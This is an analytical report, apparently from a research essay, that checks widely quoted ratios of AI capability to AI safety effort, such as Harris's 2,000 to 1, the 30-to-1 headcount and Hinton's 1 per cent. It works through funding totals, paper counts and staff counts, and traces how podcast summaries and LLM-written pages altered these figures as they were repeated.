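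The most common mistake is to divide a new capability figure by an old safety figure. This is easy to do because Stanford HAI updates its investment totals every year, while few people count safety spending at all. For example, dividing the $581.7 billion of corporate investment for 2025 by the 2023 safety total of about $145 million, which follows from Stephen McAleese's estimates, gives a ratio of about 4,000 to 1. Using the 2023 investment total of $201 billion gives about 1,400 to 1, so mixing the years nearly triples the ratio.

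Using capability and safety figures from different years can even reverse the trend. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders whose giving totals roughly $550 million for 2025, which makes the ratio for that year about 1,060 to 1. The ratio falls between 2023 and 2025 if the years match, but nearly triples if 2025 capability spending is divided by the old safety figure. The fall may not be real, because the two safety totals were calculated differently, but the tripling is certainly an artefact of the mismatched years.

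A speaker can make the opposite mistake by dividing corporate investment for 2024 by the $1.8 billion forecast in the bulletin for 2026. This gives a ratio of about 140 to 1, which makes the industry look better than it should. Using UNCTAD's forecast can distort the ratio more than either mistake. Dividing its $4.8 trillion for 2033 by the $133 million for 2025 gives about 36,000 to 1, which doesn't describe any actual or expected year.

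An equally common mistake is to compare one year's safety spending with a commitment that runs for several years. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Dividing the full $500 billion by $133 million of annual safety spending gives a ratio of about 3,800 to 1, but this uses the top of the range and counts every year of the plan at once. If the partners spend the $500 billion evenly from 2025 to 2029, the annual amount is $100 billion and the ratio is about 750 to 1. If they spend only $100 billion over the same period, the ratio is about 150 to 1.

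| Capability figure, against $133 million a year for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Stargate's upper total, $500 billion | About 3,800 to 1 |
| The same total spread over five years, $100 billion a year | About 750 to 1 |
| Stargate's lower total spread over five years, $20 billion a year | 150 to 1 |

Some commitments are for spending that has not started. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle under which payments start in 2027. Counting the contract as 2025 capability spending would overstate what OpenAI spent that year.

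Anthropic has agreements worth as much as $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some are conditional, so the company may spend less. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill for the year would be about $17.9 billion. A ratio that counted the full $807 billion as one year's capability spending would be about 45 times too high.

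The safest annual figure for Anthropic's computing spending is what the company actually spent in a year. Dividing its ten-year commitments by ten is less reliable because payments rise as suppliers deliver the chips, and because some contracts let Anthropic withdraw while others require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the chips are delivered. Reuters, citing an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, reported commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that such totals are calculated on different bases and are not interchangeable.

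Comparing a monthly figure for capability spending with a year of safety spending makes the ratio too low. Stuart Russell has used $10 billion a month for capability, which is equivalent to $120 billion a year.

### How much of the spread comes from the capability figure

The 2025 ratios in the main table all use the same $133 million for safety, yet they range from 93 to 1 to about 4,400 to 1, a 47-fold difference. The quoted claims about money and effort differ by less. Hinton's 1 per cent works out to 99 to 1, and Tristan Harris' 2,000 to 1 is about 20 times as high. The choice of capability figure could produce that whole gap even if they agreed on how much money goes to safety.

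This does not prove that differences in counting capability spending produced the gap between Hinton's and Harris's claims, since neither gave a capability figure. The 47-fold range is somewhat too wide, because the research row leaves out salaries and most developers. If, for illustration, a full count of research spending came to three times the $12.4 billion, the lowest ratio would be 280 to 1 and the range would shrink to about 16-fold. That would still account for most of the gap between the two claims.

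The choice of safety figure affects the ratio less than the choice of capability figure, at least for 2025. Air Street's $133 million and the bulletin's $550 million differ by a factor of about four. Someone who hears only "2,000 to 1" cannot tell whether the 2,000 counts research budgets, investment or data centres, and that choice can change the ratio more than tenfold.

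## Ratios counted in papers and in people

Counting papers or people avoids the argument over which dollars belong on the capability side, but somebody has to decide which papers and jobs count as safety work. Paper counts also miss much of what AI companies do.

### The Georgetown paper count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) calculated the 2 per cent it published in April 2024 using the Merged Academic Corpus, a database that combines five sources of academic papers. The database now holds more than 280 million articles, including preprints and working papers, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

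An article must pass two tests to count as AI safety research, the first of which is whether it is about AI. ETO trains a model to recognize AI articles using papers on the preprint server arXiv, which carry subject labels that authors choose and editors revise. It then runs the model on every other article since 2010 that has an English title or abstract. This identified about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, the total given in ETO's *The state of global AI research*.

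The second test is whether the article is about safety. No ready-made labels existed for this, so staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. The team then wrote 83 rules for guessing the answer, most of which look for particular words, phrases or dates. They ran the rules on those articles and 15,000 unlabelled ones to produce rough labels, then trained the final classifier on them.

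The team checked the classifier against the staff's labels. Staff had also marked about 73 per cent of the articles the classifier marked as safety research, and the classifier found about 80 per cent of the articles staff had marked. These errors partly cancel out. If these rates held across the whole corpus, about 21,900 of the 30,000 articles in the safety count would belong there, and adding the ones the classifier missed would bring the total to about 27,500.

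The rates probably don't hold across the whole corpus, though. Some of the labelled articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers were more common among them than in AI research generally. The rarer safety papers are, the more ordinary papers there are for a classifier to mark by mistake. The true total could be well below 27,500, and ETO warns of false positives. People also disagree about which articles count as safety research. When other researchers at ETO's parent centre independently labelled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the first set only 75 per cent of the time, and some of those matches would have happened by chance.

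Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5 per cent, slightly above the published 2 per cent. Rounding probably explains the difference, since 29,000 articles would be 2.4 per cent. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) also put the share at "less than 2%", but ETO's totals give a share above 2 per cent.

According to DailyAI, safety research grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, from around 1,800 articles a year to over 7,000, while AI research as a whole grew by 121 per cent. Safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled. Researchers also cite safety articles about twice as often as other AI articles, 33 times on average against 16, so weighting each article by its citations would roughly double the share again.

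### Fairness, explainability and the boundary of the count

Besides explainability research, ETO counts fairness research if it puts a particular idea of fairness into practice. A paper on making a credit-scoring model meet a stated fairness standard would qualify, but a paper arguing that the standard is the wrong one would not.

These topics make up a prominent part of the total. When ETO looked for large, fast-growing clusters of safety papers, it found themes including algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and out-of-distribution detection (noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data). None of these is mainly about advanced AI escaping human control, so the 2 per cent is not the share of research that addresses that risk.

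The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) normally excludes research agendas from its count, and it is less likely to include policy papers or papers whose main contribution is a new way of framing a problem. Some work on the risks of advanced AI takes these forms, so a narrower count focused on those risks would not simply be a subset of ETO's.

### Later editions of the same count

ETO has updated the data twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2 per cent of AI research. The newest tables cover 2019 to 2024 and give figures by country, from which the global totals can be worked out. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author from an American organisation, or 21 per cent of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The matching table for all AI research lists 261,681 American articles,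 or 14 per cent, which implies nearly 1.9 million worldwide. Safety's share would then be about 3 per cent.

Part of the rise from 2 to 3 per cent may come from changes in the data. The American share of safety articles fell from 40 per cent in the first edition to 30 per cent in the second and 21 per cent in the third. The first edition therefore contained about 12,000 American safety articles (40 per cent of 30,000), slightly more than the third. A real decline can't explain that, because American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that ETO has improved its data on authors' organisations, which is a likelier reason.

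Comparing shares within the newest edition is safer. The last column of this table divides each safety count by ETO's matching count for all AI research.

| Authors' organisation or country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
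| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |

The three American companies have a higher safety share than the United States as a whole. That could mean they take safety more seriously than universities do, or that they publish safety research more readily than their other research.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are central to the argument about AI safety, hardly appear in these data. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor in the 2024 study, and neither company is among the ten with the most safety articles in the newest edition. The engineering company Robert Bosch ranked eighth with 93 articles, and Baidu ranked tenth with only 76. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their work on their own websites, which a database of journals, conferences and preprint servers can easily miss.

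### Conference papers

A count from 2026 covers a much smaller and more selective set of papers, the 55,794 that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. The compilers used a language model to sort the papers into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent. Its share was 0.3 per cent in 2019, 1.0 per cent in 2022, 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, when 999 of 11,979 papers qualified. The number of other papers for each safety paper fell from about 300 in 2019 to about 11 in 2026.

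This count defines safety more narrowly than ETO's, with one separate class for fairness and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Safety papers made up 1.9 per cent of the three conferences' papers from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 3 per cent in ETO's data for the same years. Since the narrower definition lowers the share, most of the difference between the 8.3 per cent and ETO's 2 per cent comes from their dates. Anyone who quotes 2 per cent as the current share is relying on data that end in 2023 at the latest.

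Interpretability is the largest group in the safety class, with 657 papers. It is close to explainability, which the compilers put in a different class, and moving all the interpretability papers into that class would cut the safety share from 4.2 to 3.0 per cent. The compilers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. They also note that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which they didn't count, and that the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. They did not score how much each paper bears on existential risk.

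The compilers also looked for safety organisations and funders in the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements. They found at least one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. The search missed some of these links, but it still suggests that most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside specialist safety organisations. Totals of safety spending that add up foundation grants or safety organisations' budgets would leave out most of these researchers' costs.

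### What the leading companies publish

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards, all taken from the companies' own websites. A language model estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else from its title alone. Finke then counted each item as safety or not and fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

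The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke thought people judging OpenAI and Anthropic only on recent output might rank them equally. But the samples are small, and the uncertainty ranges around the curves overlap or nearly overlap.

Finke thought the biggest weakness was that the three companies' publications are not equivalent, since a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a list of papers. A reader also noticed that the analysis had not covered Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company puts many of its safety posts. This omission could explain at least some of the fall.

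A second reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbot models, which lowers its safety share, and that all three companies keep most of their research on improving language models private. Finke had expected the companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely share research that makes their best models more capable. If that is right, public documents can't show how a company divides its research between capability and safety.

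### The 30-to-1 gap

Tristan Harris used a ratio of people before he used ratios of money. On 9 March 2023, he and Aza Raskin, a fellow co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" at a private gathering in San Francisco. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Harris said there was "a 30 to one gap" between people building AI or doing "gain of function research" on it and people working on safety. "Gain of function" is a virology term for experiments that give a virus new abilities.

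Harris gave no headcounts for either side of the 30 to 1 ratio. The Center for Humane Technology's page for the video of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), lists sources for many of the talk's claims but none for the ratio. The claims just before and after it, about Snapchat's chatbot and universities' shrinking part in large-scale AI research, both have sources. A copy of the video page shows about 3.4 million views.

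ETO's paper count cannot be the origin of the figure. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool that holds its counts, dates the first release to May 2023, two months after the talk. An earlier estimate did exist. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) put the number of safety researchers at large AI labs at about 300, up from fewer than 100 the year before. If Harris had used those 300, the other side of his ratio would have been about 9,000 people, which is not an absurd number of AI developers. But nothing connects the two figures, and the match may be a coincidence.

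A later account, Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, uses a different unit. It covers another talk Harris gave for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that runs the summit, and describes the gap as between "those publishing papers on AI capabilities and those on AI safety". Omoro was paraphrasing, so either Harris or Omoro could have changed the unit.

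The 30 to 1 ratio describes a different balance of effort depending on whether it counts only people who publish. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running during a training run is building AI, but may never publish a paper. Counting only people who publish would remove that engineer from the capability side while keeping a university researcher who writes about biased algorithms on the safety side. ETO's totals for 2017 to 2022 work out at about 39 other articles for every safety article. That is fairly close to 30 to 1, but it is a ratio of articles under a broad definition of safety, so it can't confirm a ratio of people.

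### Safety staff at AI companies

The best-known recent headcount is by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026), Olson wrote that the number of people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson called the figures behind this "a rough estimate".

The numbers are available second-hand in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site. According to the summary, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. The summary says that the counting method is undisclosed and that the column did not define a safety job. A company could use the term for quite different jobs, including alignment research, testing models by attacking them, moderating what users do and writing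 policy.

The average also hides large differences between the companies. The summary cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total uses those numbers, DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them.

Olson's count gives about 28 other employees for each person working on safety. This only weakly supports Harris's 30 to 1, because the 28 include sales staff, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll, while Harris was talking about people who build AI. If half of the 11,000 employees were technical staff, the ratio would be about 14 to 1.

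Earlier estimates are hard to compare with Olson's 373. If Benaich and Hogarth's 300 for 2022 is the starting point, safety staff would have grown by only about a quarter in more than three years, while the companies grew enormously. Stephen McAleese's estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture, which he used to work out company spending for 2023, add up to between 25 and 95 people. Olson's figure is about four times the top of that range, which would mean much faster growth. The growth rates probably differ because the estimates use different definitions and cover different companies.

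Deciding who counts is difficult even with better access. A 2025 estimate of the whole field based its DeepMind figure on the lab's research agendas and publications, and included only teams working on safety full-time. Its compiler acknowledged that this could leave out many people who work on safety some of the time. The same estimate gave 25 full-time staff to a university centre that studies many aspects of AI. Someone who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most advanced systems.

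Headcounts also go out of date quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work) had left by August 2024. Unless OpenAI replaced them, a count made before they left would have been nearly double the number who remained.

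### Why these shares are not shares of money

Olson compared investment in safety jobs with the money going into making AI more powerful, and called the first "a rounding error". A headcount of 3.4 per cent doesn't show that, though it may well be true. To turn a ratio of people into a ratio of money, one needs to know how much each side costs per person:

money ratio = people ratio × (cost per capability worker / cost per safety worker)

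Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 34 of whom work on safety, and spends $600,000 a year on pay and overheads for each researcher. Each safety researcher also uses $400,000 of computing a year, and each of the others uses $10 million. These numbers are invented, but the $10 million is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research computing cost $8.3 billion in 2025, which would be $10 million each for 830 researchers.

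| | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 34 | 966 | 28 to 1 | 3.4% |
| Pay and overheads | $20 million | $580 million | 28 to 1 | 3.4% |
| Computing | $14 million | $9.66 billion | 710 to 1 | 0.14% |
| Total cost | $34 million | $10.24 billion | 301 to 1 | 0.33% |

The company's safety share is ten times as large by headcount as by spending. The two shares would be equal if the company gave every researcher the same computing budget. For a 28-to-1 headcount ratio to be consistent with Harris's later 2,000-to-1 spending ratio, spending per capability worker would have to be about 70 times spending per safety worker.

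Papers are even harder to convert into spending. A paper on bias in an existing model may need a public dataset and a few weeks of a doctoral student's time, but the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024 and may have produced only a few technical reports. ETO's total for AI also includes many papers that aren't capability work. About a tenth of English-language AI research applies AI to medicine, and a hospital study that uses an off-the-shelf model to read scans doesn't make that model more capable.

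Selective publishing adds another error, whose size is unknown. ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never write up much of their research, and that it cannot tell how its figures would change if they did. If companies mostly hide capability work, safety makes up a larger share of their published papers than of all their research. Hiding safety work would have the opposite effect, and Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that they found it harder than others to get permission to publish.

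## The claim that capability gets 2,000 times as much money as safety

In the spring of 2026, Tristan Harris said on several podcasts that making AI more powerful gets 2,000 times as much money as making it safe. He credited the figure to Stuart Russell. Russell has given the US Senate figures for investment in advanced AI, but neither of his two written submissions to the Senate includes an amount for safety spending or a ratio between safety spending and that investment. No published calculation of the 2,000 figure is known.

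### What Harris said

The earliest known recording of the claim dates from 4 March 2026, when Harris spoke to Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. Harris may have used it earlier, since he had been speaking publicly about AI for three years. He told Hagens that he wanted to "give the precise numbers to people". He said that Russell "did an analysis" and found "about a 2000 to one gap" between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for making it "safe or understandable".

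The ratio is a little suspicious because it is a precise number introduced with "about". Software produced the podcast's transcript, and nobody has fully proofread it. When Harris repeats the ratio a minute later, the transcript gives "2001", presumably because the software misheard "2000 to 1". The first mention is clear enough, though, and Harris used the same figure on *Modern Wisdom*, in an interview he recorded during the South by Southwest festival in Texas. The Singju Post dates that episode to 2 April.

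Harris then gave Hagens a second comparison. He said a study from the previous year had found about $155 million of spending across the most significant AI safety organisations, and he believed the companies would spend that much in a single day. At that rate, they would spend about $57 billion a year, 365 times the safety figure. With $155 million spent on safety, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 would require capability spending of $310 billion a year, or about $850 million a day.

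Both comparisons can be true only if they use different capability figures. $57 billion is a plausible total for the leading AI developers' annual spending. $310 billion is much closer to what investors put into AI companies worldwide, or to what the largest cloud companies spend on data centres. Harris presented the two together as though the second supported the first.

Harris was probably thinking of Air Street's study, which put the 2025 budgets of 11 American safety organisations at $133 million and also compared them with what the labs "burn in a day". His amount is higher, so he may have misremembered the study's figure or used another count. He had made the same comparison in January 2026 on a panel in Davos with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* (2026). There he gave the amount as "on the order of about $150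 million" and called it the total funding going into AI safety organisations, which was too broad a description if he meant Air Street's study. He did not mention 2,000 to 1 on the panel.

Harris also told the Davos audience that the companies are "not investing anything close to that on their own". This doesn't follow, since the budgets of outside organisations don't show what a company spends on its own safety team, and it is probably false. Parmy Olson's rough count found about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. At Stephen McAleese's allowance of $300,000 to $600,000 per person per year, they would cost $112 million to $224 million a year, not counting most of the computing they use.

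The capability side of Harris's 2025 ratio of 1,000 to 1 may have been private investment, since DLD's article gives the ratio after noting that most investor capital goes into new AI capabilities. The safety side also included money for "defending society".

Counting more kinds of spending as safety should make the ratio smaller, and Harris's broader version did have the smaller ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the safety money in his 2025 version went to defending society and half to making AI safe. Leaving out the first half would change the ratio from 1,000 to 1 to 2,000 to 1, even though actual spending stayed the same.

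### What Russell put on the record

Three general web searches found no text or recording in which Russell himself gives the ratio. The searches did not cover news archives, preprint servers or discussion forums, so he may have given it in an interview, a lecture or a private conversation. But it is missing from three documents where he could easily have used it.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023, describes how fast money was flowing into artificial general intelligence (AGI). It quotes the venture capitalist Ian Hogarth, who had written in the Financial Times that eight organisations raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023. Russell adds that this was about ten times the National Science Foundation's whole budget for the same period. The foundation funds research across the sciences.

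That comparison is the only funding ratio in the testimony. It sets private money for one technology against public money for many fields of research, and includes no safety spending. A senator who remembered it as a statement about AI safety would have been very wrong, though the mistake would have been understandable.

Russell also reportedly told the hearing that start-ups pursuing AGI were getting about $10 billion a month, but the written testimony does not contain that figure. Hogarth's $20 billion works out to about $6.7 billion a month, and Russell's own phrase was that "billions of dollars are being pumped each month" into such projects. He may have said $10 billion aloud, either by rounding up or because he had newer numbers. The $10 billion figure is unconfirmed until someone checks it against the full record of the hearing, which could also contain a safety figure that the written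 testimony lacks.

In the testimony's section on safety research, Russell wrote that foundations and private individuals paid for most of the work, including part of a small National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems, and that "far more is needed". He supported a suggestion by some observers for an international research organisation comparable to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, though he thought it need not have a central research facility. The section includes no ratio, and no estimate of what anyone was spending or ought to spend.

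On 6 December 2023, Russell sent a second document, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), to a Senate forum on AI risk. It repeated the $20 billion figure and the comparison with the science foundation, and changed only the description of Hogarth. Russell had introduced him in July as an experienced venture capitalist, and now introduced him as chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. The new title could make the figure seem official, but it still came from the same newspaper article of April 2023.

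The third document, Russell (2024), *AI*, is a talk to safety researchers. In it, Russell mentioned discussions of investing a trillion dollars in a future generation of data centres and said that this "sounds like a lot of money, but it's not" compared with the value of AGI, which he put at 15 quadrillion dollars or more. As in his Senate testimony, he used the large investment figures to show how strongly the value of AGI attracts money and how hard that makes it to change course, not to show how little money safety gets.

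He did ask the audience for a safety research institute with "truly global scale and funding levels", and for safety companies comparable in scale to what he called the unsafe ones, so he plainly believed there was a large gap. But he also called the idea of "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it assumes that somebody else builds the system and safety researchers then try to fix it. He wanted developers to build systems that are safe from the start. Money spent that way would count as both capability and safety spending, so it is a little odd that a ratio assigning every dollar to one or the other is attributed to him.

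Russell may still have made the estimate. The talk took place in July 2024, some twenty months before Harris's interview with Hagens, and spending rose greatly in between. The forecast of more than $600 billion in American capital expenditure on AI appeared in an article about Russell's warnings that Fortune (2026) published on 18 February, two weeks before the interview. An estimate made in early 2026 could use far larger capability figures than Russell had in 2023.

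### How the claim changed in retelling

Websites that summarise podcasts soon repeated the ratio, each with slight changes. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of the *Modern Wisdom* interview, gives the ratio as $2,000 spent on AI's power for every dollar spent on its safety, "According to Stuart Russell". The sentence doesn't mention Harris, so anyone who copies it will seem to be quoting Russell, who took no part in the interview.

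StationLM's *The Great Simplification with Nate Hagens* includes a list of people mentioned in the episode. Russell's entry reads "conducted analysis showing 2000-to-1 funding gap between AI capability and safety research". Harris had already presented the loose estimate as an analysis, but the website dropped his "about" and replaced "safe or understandable" with "safety research". The list also includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but his name appears as "Dennis Asabis", so the text probably came from software that transcribed his name wrongly.

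A week after *Modern Wisdom*, Harris appeared on the writer Sam Harris's podcast. StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* (2026) lists among the episode's "insights" that safety research is "vastly underfunded", with "a 2000:1 spending gap". The sentence does not mention Russell or any analysis. Summify, another summary site, has a similar line that calls the gap "stark" and also gives no source.

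| Date | Source | Wording of the gap | What safety covers | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Harris, in DLD | "a thousand-to-one gap" | "making AI safe or defending society" | Nobody |
| 4 March 2026 (recorded) | Harris, on The Great Simplification | "about a 2000 to one gap" | "safe or understandable" | Russell |
| 2 April 2026 | Harris, in The Singju Post | "2,000-to-1 gap" | "controllable, aligned, or safe" | Russell |
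| After 2 April 2026 | Shortform, on the same interview | "a 2,000-to-1 gap" | "making it safe" | Russell |
| 10 April 2026 (episode) | StationLM, on *Making Sense* | "a 2000:1 spending gap" | "AI safety research" | Nobody, in that sentence |
| Undated | Summify, on a Harris interview | "for every $2000 [...] only $1" | "AI safety research" | Nobody, in that sentence |

Replacing "making AI safe" with "safety research" changes what the ratio counts. A company that pays people to test a chatbot before release, or to block requests for help with weapons, is spending money on making AI safe, but most of that work is not research. Spending on safety research is therefore smaller than the spending Harris's original phrase describes, so the same ratio could not be right for both.

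All of these summaries go back to interviews with one man. In the summer of 2026, someone looking up the ratio could have found half a dozen pages that agreed, but together they were no stronger evidence for it than a single interview with him.

### Machine-written reference pages

Reference sites written by language models pose a similar problem, except that their claims may not trace back to anyone who said them. Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell* summarizes his career and views. In the page's underlying data, that summary is in a field called "llmSummary", so a large language model (LLM) probably wrote it. EA Crux Project's *Stuart Russell* appears to be a copy of the same article.

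Much of the summary may be right. It describes Russell as regarding existential risk as significant and "comparable to nuclear war". In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was about priorities and did not claim that the risks are the same size. If the summary draws on it, the model has changed the claim, much as the podcast summaries did.

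Other pages of the wiki reportedly contain two ratios for AI spending, both second-hand and unconfirmed. One is a safety-to-capability ratio of 1:10,000, and the other is a capability-to-safety ratio of between 100:1 and 150:1. Written in the same order, they differ by a factor of between 67 and 100, which is more than the gap between Geoffrey Hinton's 1 per cent and Harris's 2,000 to 1.

The EA Crux Project's table of safety resources puts global safety research at $250 million to $400 million. Capability spending of $40 billion would be 100 times the top of that range and 160 times the bottom, so the 100 to 1 ratio could have come from a calculation of this kind. With the same safety range, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would need capability spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year. The largest total for 2025, Stanford HAI's $581.7 billion of corporate investment, is less than a quarter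 of $2.5 trillion.

Some flawed calculations give ratios near 10,000 to 1. Dividing that $581.7 billion by the $50 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2020 gives about 11,600 to 1, but the two figures are five years apart. Dividing Hogarth's $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year, by the roughly $10 million a year of the National Science Foundation's safety programme gives 8,000 to 1, but leaves out every other safety funder. A language model could also have written the number without any calculation, and a reader couldn't tell from the page. The wiki's ratios illustrate how numbers of unknown origin get into circulation, but they are not evidence for or against 2,000 to 1.

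### Which figures give 2,000 to 1

Nobody has published the calculation behind the ratio, so the only way to test it is to work backwards from existing totals. The table lists pairs of totals whose ratio is roughly 2,000.

| Capability figure | Safety figure | Ratio | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion, the yearly pace of AGI fundraising in early 2023 | $46 million, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 | About 1,700 to 1 | Private against philanthropic |
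| $120 billion, from the unconfirmed $10 billion a month | $50 million, 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2020 | 2,400 to 1 | Private against mostly philanthropic |
| $253.0 billion, corporate investment in 2024 | $133 million, Air Street's 11 organisations in 2025 | About 1,900 to 1 | Private against probably philanthropic |
| $344.7 billion, private investment in 2025 | $155 million, Harris's figure for safety organisations in 2025 | About 2,200 to 1 | Private against probably philanthropic |
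| $581.7 billion, corporate investment in 2025 | $245 million to $357 million, Air Street's total plus the cost of Olson's 373 staff | About 1,600 to 2,400 to 1 | Private against philanthropic and private |
| $600 billion, expected US capital expenditure on AI in 2026 | $250 million, TipRanks' figure for 2024 | 2,400 to 1 | Private against unstated |

The first pair is the closest to a calculation that Russell could have made from his own testimony, but it counts a single funder as the whole safety field. McAleese's components add up to $145 million for 2023, and using that total lowers the ratio to about 550 to 1. The second, third and sixth pairs combine figures from different years.

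The fourth pair is the neatest, and it could explain both of Harris's ratios. Private investment in AI was $151.5 billion in 2024 and $344.7 billion in 2025. Dividing these by the $150 million he mentioned at Davos gives about 1,000 to 1 and 2,300 to 1, so his ratio could have doubled because investment did while he kept the same safety figure. This is only a guess. Stanford HAI, which published both totals, usually releases its report in April, too late for either of Harris's statements, so he or Russell would have needed another source for the same deals. The match could also be a coincidence, because with this many totals to choose from, some pair will give a ratio close to almost any round number.

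In every pair, the capability money comes from companies and investors. Most of the safety money comes from philanthropists, and no row clearly includes public money. A ratio like this compares commercial investment with charitable donations.

A second test is to calculate how much safety spending each ratio implies. The next table does this for 2025, the last full year before Harris's interviews.

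| Capability figure for 2025 | Safety money at 1,000 to 1 | At 2,000 to 1 | At 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.4 billion, research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $12.4 million | $6.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $344.7 billion, private investment | $345 million | $172 million | $34 million |
| $410 billion, capital expenditure of four companies | $410 million | $205 million | $41 million |
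| $581.7 billion, corporate investment | $582 million | $291 million | $58 million |

Published safety totals for 2025 range from Air Street's $133 million to the roughly $550 million of grants in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, before removing overlaps. Every amount in the last column is well below that range, so 10,000 to 1 is too high for 2025 with any of the capability figures. In the first row, the amounts for all three ratios fall outside the range. Nobody who counts safety spending thinks the field got as little as $12 million in 2025, so neither of Harris's ratios can describe how companies divide their research budgets.

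Harris's claim fits the other rows better. At 2,000 to 1, they imply safety spending of $172 million to $291 million, which is within the published range. At 1,000 to 1, they imply $345 million to $582 million, which is close to the bulletin's total. Both ratios are defensible for 2025 if capability means investment or data centres. The choice between them depends mainly on whether safety means the budgets of a few independent organisations or all the grants that donors made, including some that will take years to spend. Harris used the first kind of total when he cited $155 million, but described safety much more broadly when he talked about making AI safe.

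The ratio of 2,000 to 1 already looks too high for 2026, the year he made the claim. The bulletin's compiler expects about $1.8 billion of safety grants that year, which would make the ratio about 330 to 1 against the $600 billion reported in Fortune. Even if the true amount is half the forecast, and the comparison uses the $725 billion that the four largest spenders planned in total, the ratio is about 800 to 1. A strict count of AI safety would exclude some of the forecast grants, but the remainder would have to be only $300 million for the ratio to reach 2,000 to 1 against $600 billion. The compiler expects more than that from Longview Philanthropy alone.

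## The claim that safety gets about 1 per cent

The 1 per cent claim is older than Tristan Harris's ratio of 2,000 to 1, and neither comes with a published calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known user of the 1 per cent claim, has applied it to people, investment and AI work in general. It should be easier to check than Harris's ratio, because AI companies know how they divide their computing power. One of them, Anthropic, has published an estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety during one week in July 2026.

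### The forum comment of 2017

In February 2017, a forum contributor wrote that AI research had "something like 100 times as much funding" as safety research. The contributor was answering a question about whether the safety money would do more good in ordinary AI research. The answer also quotes Stuart Russell, so a reader could easily mistake the ratio for his, but the quoted passage is about bridges that stay up and contains no figure. The ratio appears to be the contributor's own. No earlier source for it is known, and the contributor gave no data.

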